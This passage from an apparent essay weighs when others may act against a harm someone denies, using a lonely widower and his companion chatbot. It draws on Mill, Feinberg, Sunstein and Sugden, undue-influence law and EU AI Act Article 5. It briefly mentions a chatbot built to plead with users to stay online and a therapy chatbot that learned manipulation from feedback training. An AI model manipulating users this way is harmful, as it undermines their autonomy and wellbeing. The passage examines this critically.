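Short excerpts also hide patterns. *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026) had child-safety experts rate single exchanges, and acknowledges that these can miss risks that build up over time. OpenAI likewise notes that signs of danger can be subtle, spread across many messages or buried in ordinary conversation. Rosa might say nothing objectionable on any evening and still become, over two years, the reason Martin stays in.

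A rater who read the whole two years of transcripts still wouldn't know what Martin would have done without Rosa, or whether he followed her suggestions. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) deals with this problem by claiming to measure only risk, not harm that occurred. It uses a language model to score the safety of replies in real health conversations from four countries. One of the researchers read a sample of the conversations and found a specific fault in all 128 that the model had labelled high-risk. This is encouraging, but someone who looks for a fault in a conversation that a model has already flagged is quite likely to find one, and the check doesn't show how many dangerous replies the model missed.

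Relatives can see things that aren't in a transcript. Of the 185 reports in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*, 90 came from someone other than the person affected. These people were asked whether the person had become isolated or stopped engaging in real relationships, which a parent or partner may know better than a clinician who reads the chat. But relatives who were worried about the chatbot use were probably much more likely than others to fill in the form, and a relative who wants more of the person's time isn't neutral.

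### Rare harms and false alarms

Accurate labels can still be misleading if the harm is rare. Suppose, as an illustration, that 1 conversation in 1,000 is harmful, and that a classifier is right 95% of the time about both harmful and harmless conversations. If it reads 100,000 conversations, it will produce these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
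| Harmless | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 flags are correct, or about 2%. The classifier catches nearly all the harmful conversations, but harmless ones are so much more common that wrongly flagging 5% of them produces far more false flags than correct ones. OpenAI makes the same point about its own system by comparing it to a test for a rare disease, which can flag more healthy people than sick ones even if it is highly accurate. The same caution applies to classifiers for disempowerment potential.

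Counting flags would also greatly exaggerate how common the harm is, since the classifier flags 5.09% of conversations when only 0.1% are harmful. Researchers can correct for this if they know the error rates:

true rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

With the right figures, this gives (5.09% − 5%) ÷ (95% − 5%), or 0.1%. But if the researchers take the false alarm rate to be 4.9% instead of 5%, the formula gives about 0.21%, more than twice the true rate. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and warned that small differences in measurement can change such figures considerably.

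A second check helps. If another classifier with the same accuracy reviewed the 5,090 flagged conversations and made its mistakes independently, about 90 harmful and 250 harmless ones would remain flagged, so roughly 27% of the flags would be correct. But the mistakes won't be independent, because both classifiers use the same text. Both could easily flag a novelist who asks for help with a character's suicide note, and a tired human reviewer might make the same mistake. Asking the novelist would quickly correct it. So even where a transcript is the main evidence, the person's own account can be the most useful addition.

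### Letting people choose their own yardstick

Self-report can also help before anyone measures anything. Researchers could ask people at the start of a trial which outcomes matter to them and how much, then measure those outcomes and apply each person's own weights. Suppose that after a year with a companion chatbot, two people both see less of their friends, which counts as −1, and sleep better, which counts as +1. Martin gave friends a weight of 0.7 and sleep 0.3. A night-shift nurse who lives alone by choice gave friends 0.1 and sleep 0.9:

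Martin: 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 1 = −0.4

the nurse: 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 1 = +0.8

The same measurements suggest that Martin's life got worse and the nurse's got better. Neither has to notice the change or work out its cause, and the researcher doesn't have to decide how much friends should matter to either of them. The researcher also asks for the weights in advance so that the chatbot can't influence them.

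This works best for people like Martin, who had a settled life before the influence began. It works less well for the gamer, whose weights might partly reflect the game, or for someone who gives friendship a low weight because she has never had a close friend. In their cases, a researcher who uses other weights has to defend them as a view about what is good for people, because the measurements can't justify them.

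## When may others act on a harm the person denies?

Suppose a year with Rosa has left Martin worse off by his own weights, but he has seen the figures and thinks they are nonsense. This harm alone doesn't show that his sister may delete the app while he is asleep. She would need a further argument about what people may do to an adult for his own good. People may also sometimes act before harm is proven. A fire officer may clear a restaurant because of a smell of gas, even if there turns out to be no leak.

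### Mill's bridge

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) gives the classic argument against interference. Mill held that society may use force or penalties against an adult only to prevent harm to others, never solely for the adult's own good. This rule restricts only compulsion, so Martin's sister may still argue and plead with him as much as he will tolerate.

Mill had two main reasons. The first is that adults usually know their own circumstances best and care most about how their lives go, so when the public interferes in personal matters, "the odds are that it interferes wrongly, and in the wrong place". Interference is less likely to be wrong for someone like the bank's customer, who has never heard of the theft. Mill's second reason is that a way of living is valuable partly because the person chose it. Proof that Martin has misjudged Rosa would weaken the first reason but not the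 second.

Mill allowed an officer to seize a man who is about to step onto a bridge he doesn't know is unsafe, if there is no time to warn him. The man doesn't want to fall into the river, so stopping him doesn't go against his will. But if the bridge is only risky, Mill thought the officer should warn him and let him decide.

In *Harm to Self* (1986), Joel Feinberg turned this exception into a general position. He accepted soft paternalism, which interferes only with choices that aren't informed and voluntary, and rejected hard paternalism, which overrides even choices that are. He also thought people may briefly stop someone to find out whether his choice is voluntary, and that the standard for voluntariness should be higher when a choice is more dangerous or harder to undo. By that standard, nobody needs to check Martin's reasons when he opens the app half asleep, but if he wanted to sign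 his house over to the company that makes Rosa, a lawyer should make sure he had thought about it.

Soft paternalism seems to suit harms that people deny, since their reports often go wrong because they lack facts or someone else has influenced them. But hardly any choice is fully informed. If a choice were involuntary whenever the person had never lived the alternative, others could interfere with anyone who had married only once. Feinberg therefore asked whether a choice is voluntary *enough* for what is at stake. Someone who wants to interfere should have to name a particular defect in Martin's choice and give some reason to think he would choose differently without it. If he lacks a fact, the remedy is to tell him, and if he understands it and still wants Rosa, the missing fact no longer justifies interfering.

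### Better off, as judged by whom?

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a gentler kind of paternalism in *Nudge* (2008). A nudge steers people towards an option without removing the others, for instance by enrolling employees in a pension unless they opt out. They say nudges should make people "better off, as judged by themselves".

Sunstein (2017) defends this standard with examples in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*. Edna, who works at a university, thinks joining its pension plan is a terrific idea but never gets round to it, so she is glad when the university enrols her. Ted wishes he could stop smoking, and frightening pictures on the packet help him stop. Sunstein calls this paternalism about means, like a satnav that gives the driver a better route than she would have found to the destination she chose.

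Mary's case is harder. Her employer enrols her in a cheap health plan and she likes it, but she would have liked the expensive plan just as much if enrolled in that instead. Sunstein concedes that the standard doesn't settle which plan is better for her, so whoever sets the default has to judge that directly. He thinks the standard is still useful because it rules out a plan that she would dislike. But most endorsed harms resemble Mary's case more than Edna's. Helen, for example, is glad that she cut off her brother, but might have been just as glad to have rung him if a different chatbot had encouraged her to.

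Sugden (2017), in *Better off, as judged by themselves*, a reply to Sunstein, disputes that hard cases have a hidden answer. Economists often imagine an inner chooser with stable preferences whom bias or ignorance leads astray, but Sugden sees no psychological basis for this assumption. He extends one of Sunstein's examples, in which a doctor persuades Thomas to have an operation by stressing what he could lose without it. Just before the operation, Thomas might read a website that stresses the risks, and wish he had refused. He has the same facts both times, and there may be no deeper preference that makes one judgment the true one. Martin might similarly think at nine in the evening that Rosa is the best thing in his life, and at breakfast that he ought to get out more.

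Sugden accepts the standard where people admit to a problem with self-control, but he and Sunstein disagree about how often they do. In Sunstein's online survey of about 200 people, 70% said they had a self-control issue, large or small. Sugden points out that this sets a very low bar, and that the question first told respondents that many people believe they have such an issue. He would rather count how many people use tools that restrain them. One British betting firm with 2.7 million online users had a "panic button" that locked gamblers out of their accounts for a while, and they pressed it about 3,000 times a week. Even if no one pressed it twice, under 6% of users would have pressed it in a year. That figure probably understates the problem, because some of the people who most need the button won't press it, but it makes the 70% much less convincing.

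The economist Mozaffar Qizilbash warns that appealing to what a person would want if she were better informed can become an excuse for overriding what she actually wants. An official who defines her good this way can ignore her objections and claim to be serving her real wishes. In a 1958 lecture, Isaiah Berlin made a similar point about rulers who oppress people in the name of those people's "real" selves. A nudge limits the danger by leaving other options open, but the same appeal to informed preferences could support a ban.

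This also affects how we should use reflective endorsement. If we predict that Martin would give up Rosa after careful thought, we have a good reason to help him think carefully. If he does think carefully and still keeps her, the prediction is no longer a reason for anyone to remove her on his behalf.

### When psychiatrists mistook difference for harm

In 1952, the American Psychiatric Association's first diagnostic manual classed homosexuality as a "sociopathic personality disturbance". Gay people who said nothing was wrong with them could not easily refute this, because a psychiatrist could treat their denial as part of the illness. Some doctors tried to change their patients with electric shocks or drugs that made them sick.

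Psychiatrists mostly met gay people who had sought treatment or got into trouble with the law. The psychologist Evelyn Hooker (1957) instead recruited 30 gay men from outside clinics and prisons, and matched them with 30 heterosexual men of similar age, education and intelligence. Experts who read the men's personality tests without knowing who was gay rated the two groups about equally well adjusted. When they saw the tests in matched pairs, they couldn't reliably tell which man was gay.

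The American Psychiatric Association dropped homosexuality as a diagnosis in 1973, after protests by gay activists and a review that the psychiatrist Robert Spitzer helped lead. Spitzer argued that a disorder should regularly involve distress or a general impairment in social functioning, and many gay people had neither. The association kept a diagnosis for people who were distressed by their orientation, and removed the last version of it from the manual in 1987.

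The psychiatrists had training, professional agreement and a theory of why their patients couldn't see the problem, but they had no way to measure what their patients were losing that didn't depend on disapproving of how those patients lived. The machinist's hearing test measures a loss without relying on such disapproval. Much of the harm that gay people did suffer came from stigma, arrest and treatment, just as disabled people suffer partly from other people's assumptions about them.

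Experts can be right about a harm the person denies, but they should be able to say what the person has lost and what evidence would change their own minds. If Martin's sister thinks his praise for Rosa only proves how attached he has become, he can't say anything that would count against her view. She should at least say what she would expect to see if he were right.

### How does the law handle consent?

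When people have agreed to something that harmed them, the law has long looked mostly at what someone else did to get their agreement.

In English contract law, a court can set aside a transaction obtained by undue influence, meaning improper pressure or unfair advantage taken of a relationship. The leading modern case is the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), which mainly concerned wives who had put up their homes as security for their husbands' debts. A claimant can shift the burden of proof by showing that she trusted the other person with her financial affairs and that the transaction calls for an explanation. The other side must then produce evidence that she acted of her own free will.

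A lender in this position should make sure that a solicitor has explained the risks to the wife. According to Estates Gazette, the solicitor must try to ensure that she understands the transaction, but independent advice "does not mean independent and competent approval". So the law protects her decision but does not require it to be sensible. Lord Nicholls, one of the judges, thought most home owners must be free to raise money on their homes if they wish.

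*Allcard v Skinner* (1887) is closer to an endorsed harm. Miss Allcard joined a religious sisterhood, took vows of poverty and obedience, and gave it nearly everything she owned. She left in 1879 and asked for her money back six years later. The Court of Appeal thought she could have recovered whatever the sisterhood still held when she left, even though she had approved of the gifts while under a vow of obedience. But a majority held that she had waited too long after she became free to take advice. The doctrine would not have helped her if she had stayed and remained content, because she would never have sued.

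A criminal prosecution can begin without the victim's request. In England and Wales, section 76 of the *Serious Crime Act 2015* makes controlling or coercive behaviour an offence if four conditions hold:

- one person engages in it repeatedly or continuously towards another;
- the two are "personally connected", for instance as partners or relatives;
- the behaviour has a serious effect on the victim;
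- the person responsible knows, or ought to know, that it will.

Harding (2015) explains that behaviour has a serious effect if the victim fears on at least two occasions that the other person will use violence, or if it causes her serious alarm or distress and has a substantial adverse effect on her daily life. The victim needn't think of the behaviour as abuse. A woman might tell the police that her husband is only protective, though his rages have frightened her out of seeing her friends. But if she is calm and happy with his control, the offence doesn't cover it. Under Scotland's Domestic Abuse Act of 2018, the test is whether a reasonable person would think the behaviour likely to cause harm, so prosecutors needn't prove that it did. This test covers more victims who don't see the problem, but it relies more on outsiders to recognise it.

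The English offence could apply to someone who is trying to help. If the gamer's sister took control of his money, locked away his computer and shouted at him whenever he played, she might seriously distress him. She would have a defence if her behaviour was reasonable in all the circumstances and she believed she was acting in his best interests, but not if she made him fear violence.

The United Nations' trafficking protocol, adopted in 2000 and known as the Palermo Protocol, deals with consent most directly. It defines the trafficking of adults by three elements: an act, such as recruiting or transporting someone; a means, such as force, fraud, deception or abuse of a position of vulnerability; and the purpose of exploitation. If the trafficker used any of these means, the victim's consent to the intended exploitation is irrelevant. For children, the act and the purpose are enough. So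 a man who deceived a woman can't defend himself by showing that she agreed to the work, or even that she says she is satisfied with it. The rule doesn't make every adult's consent to bad work worthless, because an adult's case isn't trafficking unless one of these means was used.

### What the AI Act prohibits

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act contains two bans of a similar kind. Under Article 5(1)(a), a company may not sell or use an AI system if all of the following are true:

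- the system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones;
- these have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
- people therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken;
- this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others.

Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. This rule, too, applies only if the system materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, but nobody has to show that the system impaired an informed decision. Companies that break either rule face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

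The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* interpret these bans, though they aren't binding and the Court of Justice has the final word (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025). The guidelines say that a technique can be manipulative even if the person is aware of it, if they can't control or resist its effect. The manipulation doesn't have to be intentional. A system might learn it from training on human feedback, as Williams and colleagues' simulated therapy chatbot did. The guidelines also say that psychological harm can build up over time without being immediately apparent.

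Whether the ban applies depends partly on whether the harm is "significant", as two of the Commission's examples show. A companion app may fall under the ban if its emotional cues make users dependent and could lead to suicidal behaviour. A humanlike, engaging companion may be lawful if it doesn't manipulate people in ways likely to cause serious harm or "unhealthy attachment". The guidelines don't say exactly when attachment becomes unhealthy, which is what Martin and his sister disagree about. Martin's loneliness wouldn't bring him under Article 5(1)(b), because the Commission doesn't regard loneliness as a specific social or economic situation. A company that exploited his loneliness might still break Article 5(1)(a).

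Consent still matters under the guidelines. An app can use subliminal techniques to teach someone a language if it discloses this and the person freely agrees. In another example, the Commission considers significant harm unlikely when a chatbot uses such techniques to help people stop smoking, because the health benefits outweigh the discomfort. That seems sensible, but it depends on a judgment about what is good for smokers.

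### Does restricting the company leave the user free?

All these laws mainly restrain the person or company that exerts the influence. Miss Allcard did nothing wrong by giving away her money, and the AI Act doesn't fine Martin for talking to Rosa. In a 2012 case, the Court of Appeal confirmed that judges in England and Wales can sometimes protect adults who have mental capacity but are under someone else's control. The local authority had complained about a man's treatment of his elderly parents, and it sought orders restricting him rather than them.

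This doesn't always avoid paternalism. Mill considered a similar argument from people who wanted to ban the sale of alcohol but said they didn't want to control drinkers. He replied that making wine impossible to buy restricts the drinker as much as forbidding him to drink it. Gerald Dworkin calls such policies impure paternalism, because they restrict one group to protect another. If a regulator closed Rosa's maker down for Martin's benefit, he would lose her even if no one had given him an order.

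Suppose Rosa pleads with Martin to stay whenever he says goodnight, and her maker added this to keep people online. If he wants her company but not the pleading, a rule against pleading takes away nothing he wants. Like a ban on adding chalk to flour, it gives him a better version of what he was trying to get. If he doesn't know that the company added the pleading deliberately, the rule is at most soft paternalism.

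But Martin might like the pleading. His wife used to ask him to stay up a little longer, and he may know that a product manager chose the words and still enjoy hearing them. A ban would then be hard paternalism towards him, even if it protected thousands of users whom the pleading manipulates. Regulators could partly avoid this by requiring the company to switch the pleading off by default and let adults switch it on after a plain explanation. That wouldn't work for features whose only purpose is to stop users from doing what they've chosen, such as a cancellation page that hides the button.

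Mill was unsure how the law should treat people who profit from other people's vices. He thought it should tolerate gambling, but he found it much harder to decide whether anyone should be free to keep a gambling house, since the owner has an interest in encouraging gambling. That interest is a reason to regulate companies more readily than their users. It justifies limits on how a company encourages people to use its service, but it doesn't by itself justify denying them the service.

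### How much burden for how much evidence?

Responses differ in how much they burden the person, how easily someone can reverse them and how much harm they do if the judgment behind them is mistaken. Here they are for a user like Martin:

| Response | Burden on him | Evidence it should require | Reversibility | How he can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information, such as a monthly summary of his use | A minor nuisance | A plausible risk and accurate facts | Immediate | Ignore it or switch it off |
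| Easier exit, such as one-step cancellation or a lockout he sets himself | Almost none | Signs that some users want to stop and find it hard | Immediate, or when the lockout ends | Choose not to use it |
| A changed default, such as no notifications after ten at night | Small, if he can find the setting | Evidence that most informed users would prefer it or do better with it | As soon as he changes it | Change it without giving a reason |
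| Duties on the provider, such as a ban on pleading | None or a lot, depending on whether he values the feature | Comparisons between versions of the product, and a reason to think the difference is harmful | Slow, because someone has to amend the rule | Take part in consultations, seek an exception or challenge the rule |
| Supported decision-making with someone he trusts | Some time and privacy | A particular difficulty with understanding or weighing the decision | He can end it | Choose, replace or refuse the supporter |
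| A limit on use that he can't lift | Heavy | Strong evidence of serious harm to him, a serious defect in his choice, and the failure of milder steps | It should expire by itself, but may do lasting damage | See the reasons and evidence, and appeal to someone independent |

The rows aren't strictly ordered from least to most burdensome. A ban on a feature that Martin never liked would burden him less than monthly talks with a supporter. Mild measures can also fail. Telling people about biased autocomplete didn't stop it from changing their opinions, so requiring only a warning might achieve nothing. In that case, a regulator would have a stronger reason to impose a duty on the company than to limit its customers.

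Defaults need less justification than they seem to, because the company has to choose one anyway. If Rosa messages a user every night at eleven, the company has already decided when to interrupt him. But a default becomes more like a ban if he has to go through six menus to change it.

Supported decision-making comes mainly from disability law. The state helps a person decide for herself, for instance by letting a friend explain a contract and talk through the options, instead of appointing someone to decide for her. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires states to provide access to such support, with safeguards so that these measures respect the person's wishes, last as short a time as possible and undergo regular independent review. The supporter must be someone the person trusts. Martin might reasonably prefer his neighbour to his sister if his sister has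 already made up her mind about Rosa.

Limits on use need the strongest evidence. England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 sets a useful standard for overriding an adult's decision. The law presumes that adults can decide for themselves, and an unwise decision doesn't show that they can't. Someone has to show that an impairment or disturbance of the person's mind or brain leaves them unable to understand, remember or weigh the relevant information, or to communicate a decision. A classifier's flag on Martin's conversations would fall far short of this standard, particularly since most flags are false when a harm is rare. If limiting his use turned out to be a mistake, restoring the app a year later wouldn't fully undo it, as the grief of Replika's users suggests.

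### What may anyone do about Martin?

Martin knows that Rosa is software. His sister has noticed that he used to go out twice a week and now never does. He says that his knees hurt, that the choir was dull and that he has not felt this well since his wife died.

His sister may tell him what she has noticed, invite him to Sunday lunch and ring at nine, when he would otherwise be talking to Rosa. She may also suggest a month's break, but his refusal wouldn't show that he is dependent, since people also refuse to give up things that are good for them. She shouldn't delete the app or secretly write to him as Rosa, because she would be manipulating him for his own good based on a guess about how he would otherwise live.

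The company can do more without judging Martin. It can let users set their own lockouts, make cancelling easy and tell him how it designs Rosa to keep his attention. If a trial showed that her pleading made people stay longer and see less of their friends, the company should remove the pleading or at least switch it off by default. It would need evidence of the pleading's average effect to justify this, but not proof that it harms Martin.

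A regulator could also look into the feature. Under the AI Act, anyone who has grounds to think a company has broken the rules may complain, so Martin's sister wouldn't need his permission. But all the conditions of Article 5(1)(a) would have to hold, and missing the choir probably isn't significant harm. The case would be much stronger if Rosa had persuaded users to stop taking their heart medication.

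Whether to remove companions like Rosa altogether is partly a question of numbers. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that among 1,000 people like Martin, 300 are each two points worse off with a companion and 700 are one point better off. Compare a ban with an easier way to quit that only a tenth of the harmed users take:

ban: 300 × 2 − 700 × 1 = −100

easier exit: 30 × 2 = +60

The ban protects everyone who is harmed but still does more damage than good. If 400 were harmed and 600 benefited, the ban would score +200 and the easier exit +80, so someone who cared only about total wellbeing would choose the ban. A soft paternalist would first ask whether the 600 had made informed and voluntary choices, and would want a much better reason than a favourable total to take away something that benefited them.

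Martin should also be able to answer the evidence. He might show that he had left the choir six months before he downloaded the app, which would undermine his sister's explanation. If he understood the trial results and switched the pleading back on, the company should respect that. These facts would not justify a limit he couldn't lift. But if he told Rosa one night that he was about to kill himself, the company could interrupt the conversation and try to get him help, as the officer at the bridge would. The emergency would not justify taking Rosa away permanently.

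### The other four cases

Priya's case is the simplest, because she never agreed to the letting agent's lie. Stopping him from lying takes nothing from her that she wants. She should be able to get out of the contract once she learns the truth, but if she still loves the flat, nobody should make her leave it.

Jayamma needed better options. Taking away her job at the kiln because she had accepted it too readily would have made her poorer without changing how her employers treated women. Her employers could instead have trained women to mould bricks and paid them the same as men. Offering the training would have required much less evidence about her state of mind than forcing her to change jobs, since she could have turned it down.

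Adults may overrule a child on weaker evidence than they would need to overrule Martin, because someone has to decide for the child anyway. They need better evidence as the child gets older, but the laws on chatbots for minors only partly reflect this.

When a harm is diffuse, one person's consent doesn't decide whether others may act, because much of the loss falls on other people. So even Mill's principle allows a city to charge drivers who delay everyone else, or to give buses their own lane. The students who wanted everyone to leave TikTok had a different problem, because none of them could make that happen alone. A campus vote to leave for a month would give many of them something they wanted, but it would also take the app away from students who preferred to keep it. The organisers could first ask for pledges that take effect only if enough people sign.
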